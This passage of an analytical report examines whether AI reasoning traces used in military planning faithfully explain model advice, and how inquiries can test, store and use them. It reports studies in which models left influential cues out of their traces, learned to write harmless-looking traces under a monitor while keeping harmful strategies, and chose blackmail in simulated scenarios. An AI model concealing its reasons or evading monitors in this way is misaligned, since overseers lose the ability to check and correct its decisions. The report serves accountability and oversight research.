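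The officer remembers things about the day that never reached a file, such as a phone call or a worried driver. Memory is fallible, but investigators can check these details against other people's recollections. A model questioned a week later generates a new text from whatever the file contains. It is more like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, who read a description and supplied likely reasons, than like the shoppers.

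Cross-examination also works differently with a model. If the officer gives different reasons on different days, at least one account is probably wrong or incomplete, and counsel can press the officer on the contradiction. A model may give different reasons because the software picked different tokens. It may also agree with whatever reason a leading question contains, so its agreement is very weak evidence.

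The officer is also responsible for what happened, so the officer's reasons matter legally in themselves, as Rendulic's did at Nuremberg. An inquiry has to ask a commander about those reasons, even if the answer is imperfect, and a witness who lies under oath can go to prison. No court can punish a model for a misleading trace, and only the people who built, bought or relied on the model can be held responsible for the consequences.

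Barez and colleagues give three arguments against the objection. The first is that in critical fields people's accounts are checked against direct evidence such as official documents, whereas users often accept traces without checking them. That is true of current practice, but a military could check traces against documents too. The second is that training can teach a model to keep its real objective out of its text, while people don't normally learn to separate what they say from what they think. The claim about people is open to doubt, since preparing for a hearing can teach a witness to do this.

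Their third argument is the best one, and it reverses the usual comparison in the model's favor. A model's account of its own reasoning is less reliable than a person's, but a model is much easier to experiment on. Engineers may examine its internal computation, and they can run it again on the same file with the commander's remark deleted. Nobody may examine an officer's brain that way, and the officer cannot repeat the decision without having heard the remark.

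The comparison with people holds in two respects. Experienced investigators treat a person's account of their own motives as a claim that needs support, however fluent and sincere it is, and an inquiry should treat a trace the same way. Both kinds of account are also often right. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people report causes accurately when the real cause is obvious and plausible, and a bridge that can't carry the trucks is a very obvious cause.

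The trace can also contaminate the officer's account. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that an officer who reads the trace before the interview could sincerely adopt its reasons. The investigator would then have a witness and a document that agree about the bridge, and might count them as two sources when there was only one. Interviewing the officer before anyone shows them the trace would avoid this.

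## Testing a stored trace and producing more reliable explanations

An investigator who suspects that a commander's remark swayed a model can delete the remark and run the model again. This test requires a complete record and a working copy of the model. It also takes many runs, because a language model can give different advice on the same input.

### A procedure for investigators

The cheapest checks come first, and the first two are possible even if the model is no longer available.

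1. Confirm that the record is complete. Every request to another program should have a stored response, and the file should hold every document the model received, as it stood that day.
2. Check the trace's factual claims against those documents. If the trace gives the bridge's limit as 30 tonnes, the survey should give the same figure.
3. Replay the model on the unchanged inputs, perhaps 200 times, and count each recommendation.
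4. Change one input, such as the commander's remark, and replay the model the same number of times.
5. Compare the two sets of recommendations, and count how many traces from the unchanged inputs give the tested input as a reason.

The first step may show that even an untampered record has gaps. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) tested software that seals records of AI agents' work. The software detected all three kinds of tampering in the test and captured every expected call to a model. But it captured only about 65% of the evidence that the test scenarios should have produced, because it did not yet record some kinds of events.

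Engineers sometimes use "replay" to mean returning stored responses without running the model. The software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up each request in the log and returns the recorded response. This can help reconstruct what happened, but it can't show what the model would have advised without the commander's remark, because the log has no response to a request that omits it, so steps 3 and 4 require running the model.

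However, the tools the model consulted should still use the original data. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that querying a live tool after its data has changed answers a different question from reusing the stored response. If staff have since corrected a target database, a live query would give the model the corrected entry. A changed brief may also lead the model to make a new request that has no stored response, so investigators may need a copy of the whole database from the day of the original run.

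Investigators may not know which input to change. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a sample of inputs and suggest factors that might affect decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They produced two versions of each input, with and without the factor, and compared the decisions of seven models. In one test, they added a sentence about a loan applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its responses cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and acceptable in the other.

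Replaying one brief 200 times would not reveal an effect that small. Arcuschin and colleagues found it by testing 2,500 applications and looking only at the pairs where the two decisions differed. If the added sentence had no effect, about as many decisions should have changed in one direction as in the other. An inquiry could use this method on all of a unit's recommendations from a given month.

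Testing many inputs also produces false alarms. If an investigator tests 20 lines that have no effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Arcuschin and colleagues guard against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of factors they test, which would give a threshold of 0.25% for 20 lines.

The edits need controls too. Deleting a line shortens the brief, so investigators should also try deleting an unrelated line of similar length. They should not add a request for an explanation to the prompt, because such requests can affect a model's performance, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes.

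### Why identical inputs give different answers

Some of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. The software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so it would pick the same tokens if the seed and the probabilities were the same.

The probabilities can also vary slightly because computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. A machine that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 101.

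Servers often change this order because they process several users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that batch size affects how the chips divide up the additions. The same batch may give the same result every time, but, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a user's request can land in a different batch on each run. Requests that other officers send at the same time could therefore slightly alter the probabilities behind one officer's advice.

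Usually this makes no difference. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random selection switched off and produced 80 different texts. OpenAI warns customers about such differences, and according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) it provides a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes.

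A valid replay needs the items that a well-designed platform logs, plus the exact weights and their numerical precision, the sampling settings, the seed, and details of the serving software and chips. If the developer has withdrawn the model, a replay on its successor shows only what the successor would advise. A military that runs its own model can remove much of the rounding problem with software that gives the same result regardless of which other requests are in the batch, if the hardware stays the same.

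The seed can also be used to test a stored trace. Karvonen and colleagues feed a stored text into a trusted copy of the model and check whether that copy would have picked the same tokens with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens match when the model and settings are right. If a more compressed version of the model produced the text, the check almost always detects this within 300 tokens. In principle it could also expose a sentence that someone inserted into a trace, though the experiments concentrated on wrong settings and software faults. Passing the check would show that a trace is authentic, but not that it is faithful to the model's reasoning.

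### A worked example

In an invented example, a staff asks a model to choose between two ways of moving a battalion across a river. Course A uses a nearby bridge, and course B is a longer route over a stronger one. The brief includes a line stating that the commander prefers B. The model recommends B, and its trace cites the capacity of the nearby bridge. Investigators later replay the original brief 200 times, then replay it another 200 times without the line about the commander's preference.

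| Version of the brief | Replays | Recommended course B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 164 (82%) |
| Without the commander's preference | 200 | 82 (41%) |

The difference is 41 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if investigators repeated the experiment, is:

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 200 + 0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.044

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, on either side of the difference. It runs from about 32 to 50 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. With this model, these settings and this brief, the commander's line makes course B much more likely.

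Only six of the 200 traces from the original brief, or 3%, mention the preference. By the formula from the thyroid experiment, at least half of the 164 recommendations for B, or 82, depended on the line. At least 76 traces therefore left out an influence that changed the model's recommendation.

The bridge may still have mattered. If the investigators raised the nearby bridge's capacity, left the commander's line in, and found that the model picked B in only 15% of replays, the trace would have given one real reason and omitted another. If the model still picked B in about 82% of replays, the stated reason would have had little or no effect, and the trace would be much more misleading.

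### What replays can't prove about the original run

The replays measure a tendency. They put bounds on the probability that the original run, which the commander acted on, would have recommended B without the line, but they can't show whether it would have.

If 100 runs, each with its own random numbers, were performed twice with those same numbers, once with the line and once without it, about 82 would end in a recommendation of B with the line and about 41 without it. At least 23 runs would end in B both times, because 82 + 41 is 23 more than 100, and at most 41 would, because only 41 end in B without the line. So between 41 and 59 of the 82 runs would end in B only with the line, and the chance that the original run was one of them is between 50% and 72%.

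Tian and Pearl (2013) prove the general version of this result in *Probabilities of Causation*. The result assumes that the original run was an ordinary draw from the same process as the replays, which would be false if, say, the contractor had changed a setting in between. More replays would make the 82% and 41% estimates more precise but would not close the gap between 50% and 72%.

Tian and Pearl also note that courts have often assigned legal responsibility when a cause more than doubles the risk of an outcome, since the cause then more likely than not produced it. Here the line exactly doubles the rate, from 41% to 82%, so the evidence just fails to meet that rule. With only 200 replays of each version, the true lower limit could also be about 40%.

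With a saved seed, investigators could rerun the model with the same random numbers and only the line removed. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) develops this method, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer suitable random numbers from the text if nobody saved them. The result would still be hard to interpret, because once the new text diverges from the old, the number that helped pick the 300th token of one argument helps pick the 300th token of a different argument. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that inferring the numbers from the text always favours the original tokens, which could lead an investigator to underestimate the line's effect.

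Investigators who have the raw trace can instead restart the model partway through it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated scenarios in which four models resorted to blackmail. They cut each trace before a chosen sentence and had the model continue 100 times, then compared the outcomes with and without that sentence's content. Because the models often repeated a deleted idea later, the researchers kept removing it until it no longer reappeared. Sentences about self-preservation, which a reader would naturally take for the motive, had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

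Sentences that Macar and colleagues wrote themselves had small and unstable effects, partly because the models ignored text that did not fit. An investigator should therefore let the model generate the alternatives. The researchers also found that unmentioned hints affected traces gradually. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. So there may be no single sentence in a trace where the commander's preference took effect.

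### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability tools examine the numbers inside a model, and they can work on the original text instead of generating new text. With the weights and the stored tokens, engineers can pass the whole text through the model at once and recompute its internal activity at every token. If they use the same model that produced the text, the results should match the original except for rounding differences, because the software doesn't pick the tokens again.

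Barez and colleagues propose linking each step in a trace to internal activity, then suppressing that activity to see whether later steps and the answer change. Researchers have already used internal evidence from a single case to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer, which its trace did not reveal. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) searches one recorded run for "decision pivots", moments when the model's probabilities are unstable and its approach may change. In the river example, engineers could look for a pivot and test whether the commander's preference was pushing the model towards B.

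However, suppressing one part of a computation can disturb others. A model may also have several routes to the same answer, so removing one that contributed can leave the answer unchanged. According to Barez and colleagues, the most detailed methods scale poorly, and those that need less computation give coarse results or show only correlations. Most methods also analyse single tokens, while a step in a military argument may take a whole sentence. For a closed model, the developer may be the only party able to apply these methods, and it may have an interest in the result.

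An inquiry that receives evidence from inside a model should ask how often the method that produced it is wrong in cases where the answer is known, such as briefs where someone planted a remark and replays confirmed its effect. Without an error rate for the model in question, such evidence is best used to choose what to replay or to support what replays have already shown.

### Training models to give accurate reasons

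Tests like these take time, so researchers are also trying to make the explanations more reliable. One approach is to judge an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models. They gave other models a question, the tested model's answer and a similar question, and asked them to predict its answer to the second. They then added the tested model's explanation and asked again. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

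gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that was achieved, so a rise from 80% to 86% would be a gain of 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces. But 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men instead of continuing into the women.

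*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns this test into a training method. As in a hint test, a model answers a question with and without a planted cue. A second model reads the trace from the run with the cue and predicts the first model's answer without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence. Training then makes the model more likely to produce traces that allow correct predictions and less likely to produce traces that don't. The method also penalizes traces that attribute the answer to a cue that had no effect.

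The training worked well on planted cues. On one set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that a reader could identify from the trace rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The paper's overall score, which combines detection with avoiding false alarms, rose by 35 points. Telling a model how the test worked also helped, but much less than training.

The trained model may still defer to the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. In its trace after training, the model first reasons that it was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its response to match the user's view. A commander would want to know that a recommendation had been adjusted in this way, even if disclosing the adjustment didn't change the recommendation.

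The gains were much smaller for ordinary variations on a question than for planted cues, with predictions improving by only about 2 points. On a set of law questions, even that improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better traces. Training on cues didn't carry over to ordinary variations. It also barely helped with cues against an answer, where the score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one. A model trained this way might disclose the influence of "the commander prefers the southern road" but not of "the commander dislikes the northern road", even though both remarks favour the southern road when there are only two roads.

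*Position* proposes a broader version called self-consistency training. Whenever a trace names a deciding factor, developers would change that factor and penalize the model if its behaviour contradicted the trace. The paper reports no new experimental results. It acknowledges that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming overly cautious, and that forced consistency could reduce its performance. It also cites work in which consistency training made models defer more to users, so a headquarters could end up with a model that explains its reasons accurately but defers too readily to the commander.

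### Deriving the decision with a solver

A different approach takes the final decision away from the language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's requirements into logical statements and extracts the relevant facts from the patient's record, marking each as observed, filled in under a stated policy, or unresolved. The decision then comes from a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Another solver finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

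Anyone can rerun the solver on the same statements and get the same decision. If the stated reason for rejecting a patient is low kidney function, changing the record to show adequate kidney function must reverse the decision. Ordinary language models often fail this test. When researchers edited records to remove the models' stated reasons for rejection, the models changed their decisions in only 27% to 65% of cases. Those figures are approximate because a clinician who checked a sample of the edits found only about 80% valid.

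VERDICT was also slightly more accurate. With GPT-4.1, it made the right decision on 90.2% of 552 patient-trial pairs, compared with 87.9% for the best ordinary method. One clinician compared its explanations with those of two other systems and preferred VERDICT's in 24 of 32 cases, with five ties.

The guarantee covers only the logical version of the case. If the language model misses a fact or mistranslates a requirement, the solver will reason correctly from that error to a wrong decision. In a second test, VERDICT disagreed with the official judgement in 59 of 363 cases. Mistranslation caused ten of these disagreements, and different assumptions about missing information caused 31. The patient records were also synthetic. They were tidier than real patient records, and tidier still than a military planning file.

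### How much of a military judgement fits into rules

Although VERDICT's results don't extend directly to military advice, its design suggests which parts of a recommendation a solver could handle. Some conditions are already close to formal rules, such as whether a loaded truck exceeds a bridge's limit, whether a target is on a no-strike list, or whether an officer has authority to approve an attack. Stating such rules in a prompt is no substitute for a solver, because even when the researchers applied their policy for missing information to each requirement in turn, ordinary models reached the decision the policy required only 71% to 81% of the time.

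Military law has a rule for missing information, which is that a building such as a school is presumed to be civilian if there is doubt. A solver could apply this rule whenever a building's use was unresolved, but deciding whether the evidence leaves any doubt would still require judgement.

The hardest questions lack this structure. The law sets no number at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and a list of facts about a boat's speed and silence doesn't settle whether it is hostile. A ministry could require a general's approval above a certain number of expected deaths, and a solver could enforce that rule. But the threshold would determine who decides, not whether the attack is lawful. It would be better to enter such a judgement as a fact with a name and time, for example that a particular commander assessed at 14:20 that the expected harm was not excessive. The solver could then show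 exactly what depended on that judgement.

A solver would not have corrected the database entry that reportedly labelled the school in Minab as a military target, because it would have accepted the label as an observed fact. But if the entry's imagery was seven years old, as reported, and the system had its date, a rule requiring target imagery to be less than a year old would have blocked a recommendation. The solver would also have identified newer imagery as the change needed. Commanders might have overridden that result, but the record would then show which rule they overrode.

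## Policies for keeping and using traces

Solvers can take over only part of a recommendation, so military staffs will keep getting advice from ordinary language models, whose traces may not explain it. A ministry should decide what to do with those traces before anything goes wrong, because by the time an inquiry opens, someone may have deleted them or begun quoting them as the reasons for the decision. The defence bills before Congress would require some kind of record but don't set rules for using it.

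| Policy | What an inquiry gains | What it loses | What a headquarters must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep no traces | Protection from a ready-made rationale | Errors and warnings that appeared only in the trace | Fix the deletion rule in advance, and still keep inputs, answers and approvals |
| Keep traces as the official explanation | A quick, readable account of every recommendation | Accuracy wherever a trace is unfaithful, and probably the commander's own reasons | Store a readable trace each time and have an officer adopt it |
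| Keep traces as technical data marked as unverified | Errors, warnings and leads to test | Time, because every claim about causes needs other evidence | Store the raw trace with its inputs, label it and train the people who read it |
| Keep traces sealed for expert examination | The same material, read by people who can test it | Speed and public scrutiny | Appoint a custodian outside the command and pay for experts with clearances |

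The last three policies can store the same text, but they differ in who may read it and what a reader may conclude from it.

### Who supports something similar

Commercial practice comes closest to keeping no traces. The large American developers withhold the raw text, and a customer who never requests summaries stores no reasoning. A military lawyer might also defend deleting traces that reveal what the staff were thinking, since many governments keep staff discussions confidential so that officials can raise bad ideas freely. The argument doesn't extend to other traces, because a model has no career that a bad idea could harm.

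A ministry could end up using traces as the official explanation without deciding to. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until several safeguards exist, including explainability and traceability in all systems. It doesn't ask for reasoning traces, but storing them would be an easy way to claim that a system is explainable. Perry lists "high-level rationale generation" among the best available substitutes for real insight into a model, but concedes that no existing language model can reliably explain its own decisions.

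Perry's main proposal is closer to keeping traces as technical data. Perry argues that commanders in a fast-moving fight shouldn't wait for a model's explanation, but that the military should log the model's inputs, processing steps and outputs for later review, much as a fighter jet's flight recorder stores data for crash investigators. Perry's historical example is the failed 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, where reviewers followed the trail of decisions and found breakdowns in planning and coordination. The flight-recorder comparison makes traces seem more reliable than they are, because a recorder stores sensor measurements, while a trace is text that the system under investigation generated about its own task. Barez and colleagues would also keep using traces for communication and monitoring, but would treat them as explanations only if someone has verified them.

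The nearest precedents for sealed traces come from aviation. US law generally bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing cockpit voice recordings to the public, although it can publish relevant parts of a transcript. The American military often investigates a serious aircraft accident twice, once for safety and once for legal purposes. Some witnesses in the safety investigation receive confidentiality, while the legal investigation produces a report that the military can release. In a sealed archive of traces, an inspector general or a court would hold the key. The encrypted reasoning that Claude models return is not sealed in this way, because the developer holds the key.

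Human Rights Watch counts classification and trade secrets among the causes of opacity in military AI, and sealing traces would add another. Bereaved families would have to rely on experts they hadn't chosen. A commander facing charges would need their own expert with access to the sealed trace, since it might contain the best evidence for the defence.

### Arguments for keeping traces

A trace may contain an error that appears nowhere else, such as the delivery counted twice in the fuel plan. An investigator can find such an error without first deciding whether the trace is faithful, then use replays to test whether the error changed the advice.

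Another common but weaker argument for keeping traces is that they reveal which source a model relied on. The stored inputs already show what the model received, and a trace can cite a document that did not affect its output. But a trace can expose a gap in the log. If the convoy trace gives the trucks' weight as 34 tonnes and no stored document contains that figure, either the model invented it or the platform failed to store something.

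A trace may also preserve a warning that the officer could have read. Commanders who know that every warning will be archived might prefer a screen that doesn't display warnings. A ministry that requires units to keep traces should therefore also specify which warnings the platform must display.

Deletion is permanent, while a ministry that keeps its traces can still delete them later. Better methods may eventually extract more information from the same text, and engineers already need the stored tokens to recompute a model's internal activity. But a leak is also permanent, so this is only a reason to keep traces that the military can protect.

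Any retention rule should apply automatically to every recommendation. If each unit chose what to keep, the archive would fill with traces that made the unit look careful, and an investigator couldn't tell whether a missing trace was routine or suspicious.

### Arguments against keeping them

The main objection to keeping traces is that a trace may give a false rationale that investigators then believe. The experiments on readers support this worry, but deleting traces wouldn't remove the risk. Anyone with the rest of the file could still ask a model to explain the old advice, and that after-the-fact explanation would be worse evidence than the trace, even if readers found it more helpful. A ministry that deletes traces to avoid false rationales would have to keep such explanations out of its files too.

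Traces also create a security problem. One paragraph of a trace may combine facts that the staff had kept in separate compartments. A large archive might show an enemy what kind of evidence leads the system to describe a building as military or a boat as hostile, and the enemy could then fake or hide that evidence. These risks are good reasons to restrict access to traces but weaker reasons to delete them, because an inquiry needs the model's inputs and answers anyway, and those contain most of the same secrets.

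The hardest objection to answer seems to be that traces may displace the commander's own written reasons. A commander who approves a recommendation with three pages of fluent reasoning attached has little incentive to add a paragraph. An inquiry would then know in detail what the model wrote and almost nothing about what the commander thought, although the legal questions are mostly about the commander. This is a prediction about staff habits, and nobody seems to have measured it. The risk would be greatest if the trace were the official explanation, and lower if the trace were sealed, because staff couldn't use it to fill a gap in the paperwork.

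Most headquarters would probably do best to keep raw traces as unverified technical data. They could borrow one feature of the sealed archive by closing access to the traces when an inquiry opens, until the officers involved have given their accounts, so that the traces can't influence those accounts. Permanent sealing makes more sense for traces that draw on the most sensitive intelligence.

### When training rewards lawful-looking traces

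How a ministry uses traces can also change what future traces contain. Suppose a contractor trains a model with reinforcement learning and gives it a higher score when its trace looks lawful. The model can earn that score by producing a more lawful plan, or by keeping the same plan and rewording the trace. If an unlawful plan scores higher than a lawful one for speed or effect, an unlawful plan with a lawful-looking trace gets the highest total, and training makes that combination more likely.

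Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which researchers based part of the models' reward on a monitor's verdict about their traces. The models learned, without being taught to conceal anything, to write harmless-looking traces while still carrying out harmful strategies.

Training can make a trace less useful as evidence. In a hypothetical case, if a paragraph on proportionality appears with 90% of lawful plans and 45% of unlawful ones, finding it doubles the odds that a plan is lawful. If training raises both figures to 99%, finding the paragraph does not change the odds.

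Even if the training improves the plans, as a contractor might argue, it may not be worthwhile, because reviewers could miss more of the unlawful ones. Suppose that before training, 100 of every 1,000 plans are unlawful and 60 of those have traces that reveal the problem. After training, only 80 are unlawful, but just eight of those have traces that reveal it. Reviewers who relied on the traces would then miss 72 unlawful plans instead of 40.

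Even with good intentions, a ministry might choose between two suppliers by asking its lawyers whose traces read better, or a platform team might rewrite its instructions until every trace mentions civilians. Both choices reward legal language in the traces rather than the lawfulness of the plans. The pressure to do this would be strongest if traces were the official explanation of decisions, since everyone's reputation would depend on how the traces read.

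A contract could reduce the problem by requiring the supplier to grade plans rather than traces, disclose any reward it has ever applied to traces, and keep the military's archive out of training. These terms wouldn't remove it entirely, because the same model writes the plans and the traces, and training its plans to sound lawful could also affect its traces. Training that rewards accurate traces, such as Hase and Potts's method, is less risky because it compares the trace with what the model does when a cue is removed.

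### Labels and corroboration

The label "AI-generated" is too vague for an inquiry. A useful label would record which version of the model generated the text, whether the text is a raw trace, a summary or an after-the-fact explanation, whether the officer could see it, and whether anyone has tested if it explains the recommendation. For an untested trace, the label might read, "Raw trace, not displayed to the user. Nobody has tested whether it explains the recommendation."

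Investigators could update the label after testing, and Barez and colleagues provide a rough scale for this. They call a trace actively misleading if it justifies an answer that a hidden bias produced. They call it partially useful if the model corrected a mistake without saying so, because the answer is right but the written reasoning may be wrong. If the model used a shortcut it didn't mention, they call the trace incomplete rather than false, and useful once someone has validated it.

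Labels don't affect all readers equally. In the West Point experiment, describing the adviser as still in testing made the cadets more cautious but hardly affected the public. Labels also get lost when someone pastes a passage from a trace into a report. The platform could repeat the label on every page of an exported trace, but investigators would still need training in what it means.

A stricter rule would bar inquiries from citing a trace alone as the reason for a model's recommendation or a person's decision. Similarly, under Military Rule of Evidence 304, an American court-martial can use a confession against the accused only if independent evidence supports its trustworthiness. Confessions need this check because they are persuasive, even though the rule doesn't presume them false, and traces could need one for the same reason.

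The supporting evidence must be independent of the trace. A replay could support a claim about the model, and a display log together with testimony could support a claim about the officer. A summary of the same trace would not qualify, nor would an interview with an officer who had read the trace beforehand. The ban shouldn't cover claims that certain text, such as a warning or a mistake in arithmetic, existed at a certain time, because a properly authenticated trace can prove that by itself.

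### The commander's statement and the Chenery rule

A separate statement by the person who decides is the best protection against a trace that displaces human reasons. It could be three or four sentences long and would give the decision, the facts that mattered most, any serious alternative, and which parts of the model's output the commander had seen. The commander would sign it before acting if time allowed.

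At two minutes each, statements for 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran would have taken US forces more than 33 hours, or a little over three hours per officer if ten approving officers had shared the work. Perry would probably object that speed is itself a weapon. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a faster method can't use the resulting lack of time to excuse missed precautions, and similar reasoning could apply to missing statements. A single statement for a group of similar targets would be quicker to write but would include less detail about each one.

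American administrative law offers a model for how to use such statements. The Securities and Exchange Commission had relied on fairness rules developed by courts when it refused to let a utility company's managers exchange shares they had bought during its reorganization for shares in the new company. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those rules didn't support the order, and it refused to uphold the order on grounds the agency hadn't relied on. The case went back to the commission, which reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

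Under the Chenery rule, courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and its lawyers can't substitute better ones later. An explanation that a model generates after a strike would be the kind of later reason the rule excludes. The original trace is harder to classify. It existed before the decision, but it isn't the commander's reasoning unless the commander adopted it. If the commander signed a statement adopting the trace, the trace would become the official ground for the decision even if it didn't accurately reflect the model's computation, because Chenery concerns the reasons an agency gives, not how its advisers reached their advice.

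Courts sometimes check an official's stated reasons against evidence of how the decision was made. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because evidence of how officials had reached the decision made that reason appear contrived. A military inquiry could similarly compare a commander's statement with the platform's logs.

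The Chenery rule has little direct force over combat decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main basis for court review of federal agencies, excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war. The rule's usual remedy, sending a decision back to the agency for better reasons, also cannot undo a strike. Chenery can apply to more ordinary military decisions, such as a board's refusal to correct a soldier's service record.

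A military inquiry should not copy the rule completely. A commander on trial must be free to give an explanation that isn't in the file, because the court has to determine what the commander actually believed. A safety inquiry also needs to hear about causes that nobody wrote down at the time. Both should give a new explanation less weight than one recorded at the time and require more support for it, but they should still hear it.

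### Expert testimony and proposed Rule 707

An inquiry needs a witness who can explain what a trace can prove, and an officer who only used the system may not know. American federal courts face the same problem. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no evidence rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, but it doesn't clearly cover an ordinary witness who repeats a machine's conclusion.

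Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap. The advisory committee that drafts evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a version for comment. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the Justice Department dissented, arguing that Rule 702 was sufficient and that the new rule addressed speculative needs. Others objected that "machine-generated" evidence could include routine location data and surveillance footage, or that the cost of experts would favour wealthy litigants.

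The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes the new draft, which covers only artificial intelligence. Anyone offering AI output that amounts to expert opinion would have to show that it was helpful, was based on sufficient facts and came from reliable methods that were reliably applied. They would ordinarily need an expert to show this, and they would have to notify the other side.

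Several points in the committee's accompanying note would suit a military inquiry. The note recommends that courts ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If an inquiry asked the same questions, a headquarters that kept no traces would have to explain that choice. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been shown, unless something like a validation study demonstrates a low error rate. The note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

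An inquiry would have to apply the validation test with care, because accurate advice doesn't prove that a model's explanations are accurate. A model might choose the right route 98% of the time and still omit the commander's influence from most of its traces. The draft rule would probably apply if a lawyer offered the convoy trace to prove that the bridge was too weak, but probably not if the lawyer offered it only to show that a warning was on the officer's screen, because that use doesn't depend on the model being right.

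Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. After the advisory committee's May meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest effective date more than three years away. In August, U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) listed changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not Rule 707. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from an advocacy group. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

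Even if the proposed federal Rule 707 were adopted, it wouldn't automatically govern courts-martial, which follow the Military Rules of Evidence. Federal amendments normally carry over after 18 months, but only where the military rules have a parallel provision. The military's own Rule 707 is unrelated and bars the results of polygraph tests. Until the rules change, a military judge could still demand an expert under the military version of Rule 702.

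Formal rules of evidence don't bind most military inquiries, because they are not trials. An Army officer conducting an administrative investigation can consider almost any relevant material and needs only to find that the evidence favours one conclusion over another. The officer could put an unfaithful trace into the findings without checking it and still break no rule. A defence ministry could prevent this without waiting for the courts by adding the draft rule's questions and the ban on uncorroborated traces to its instructions for investigators.
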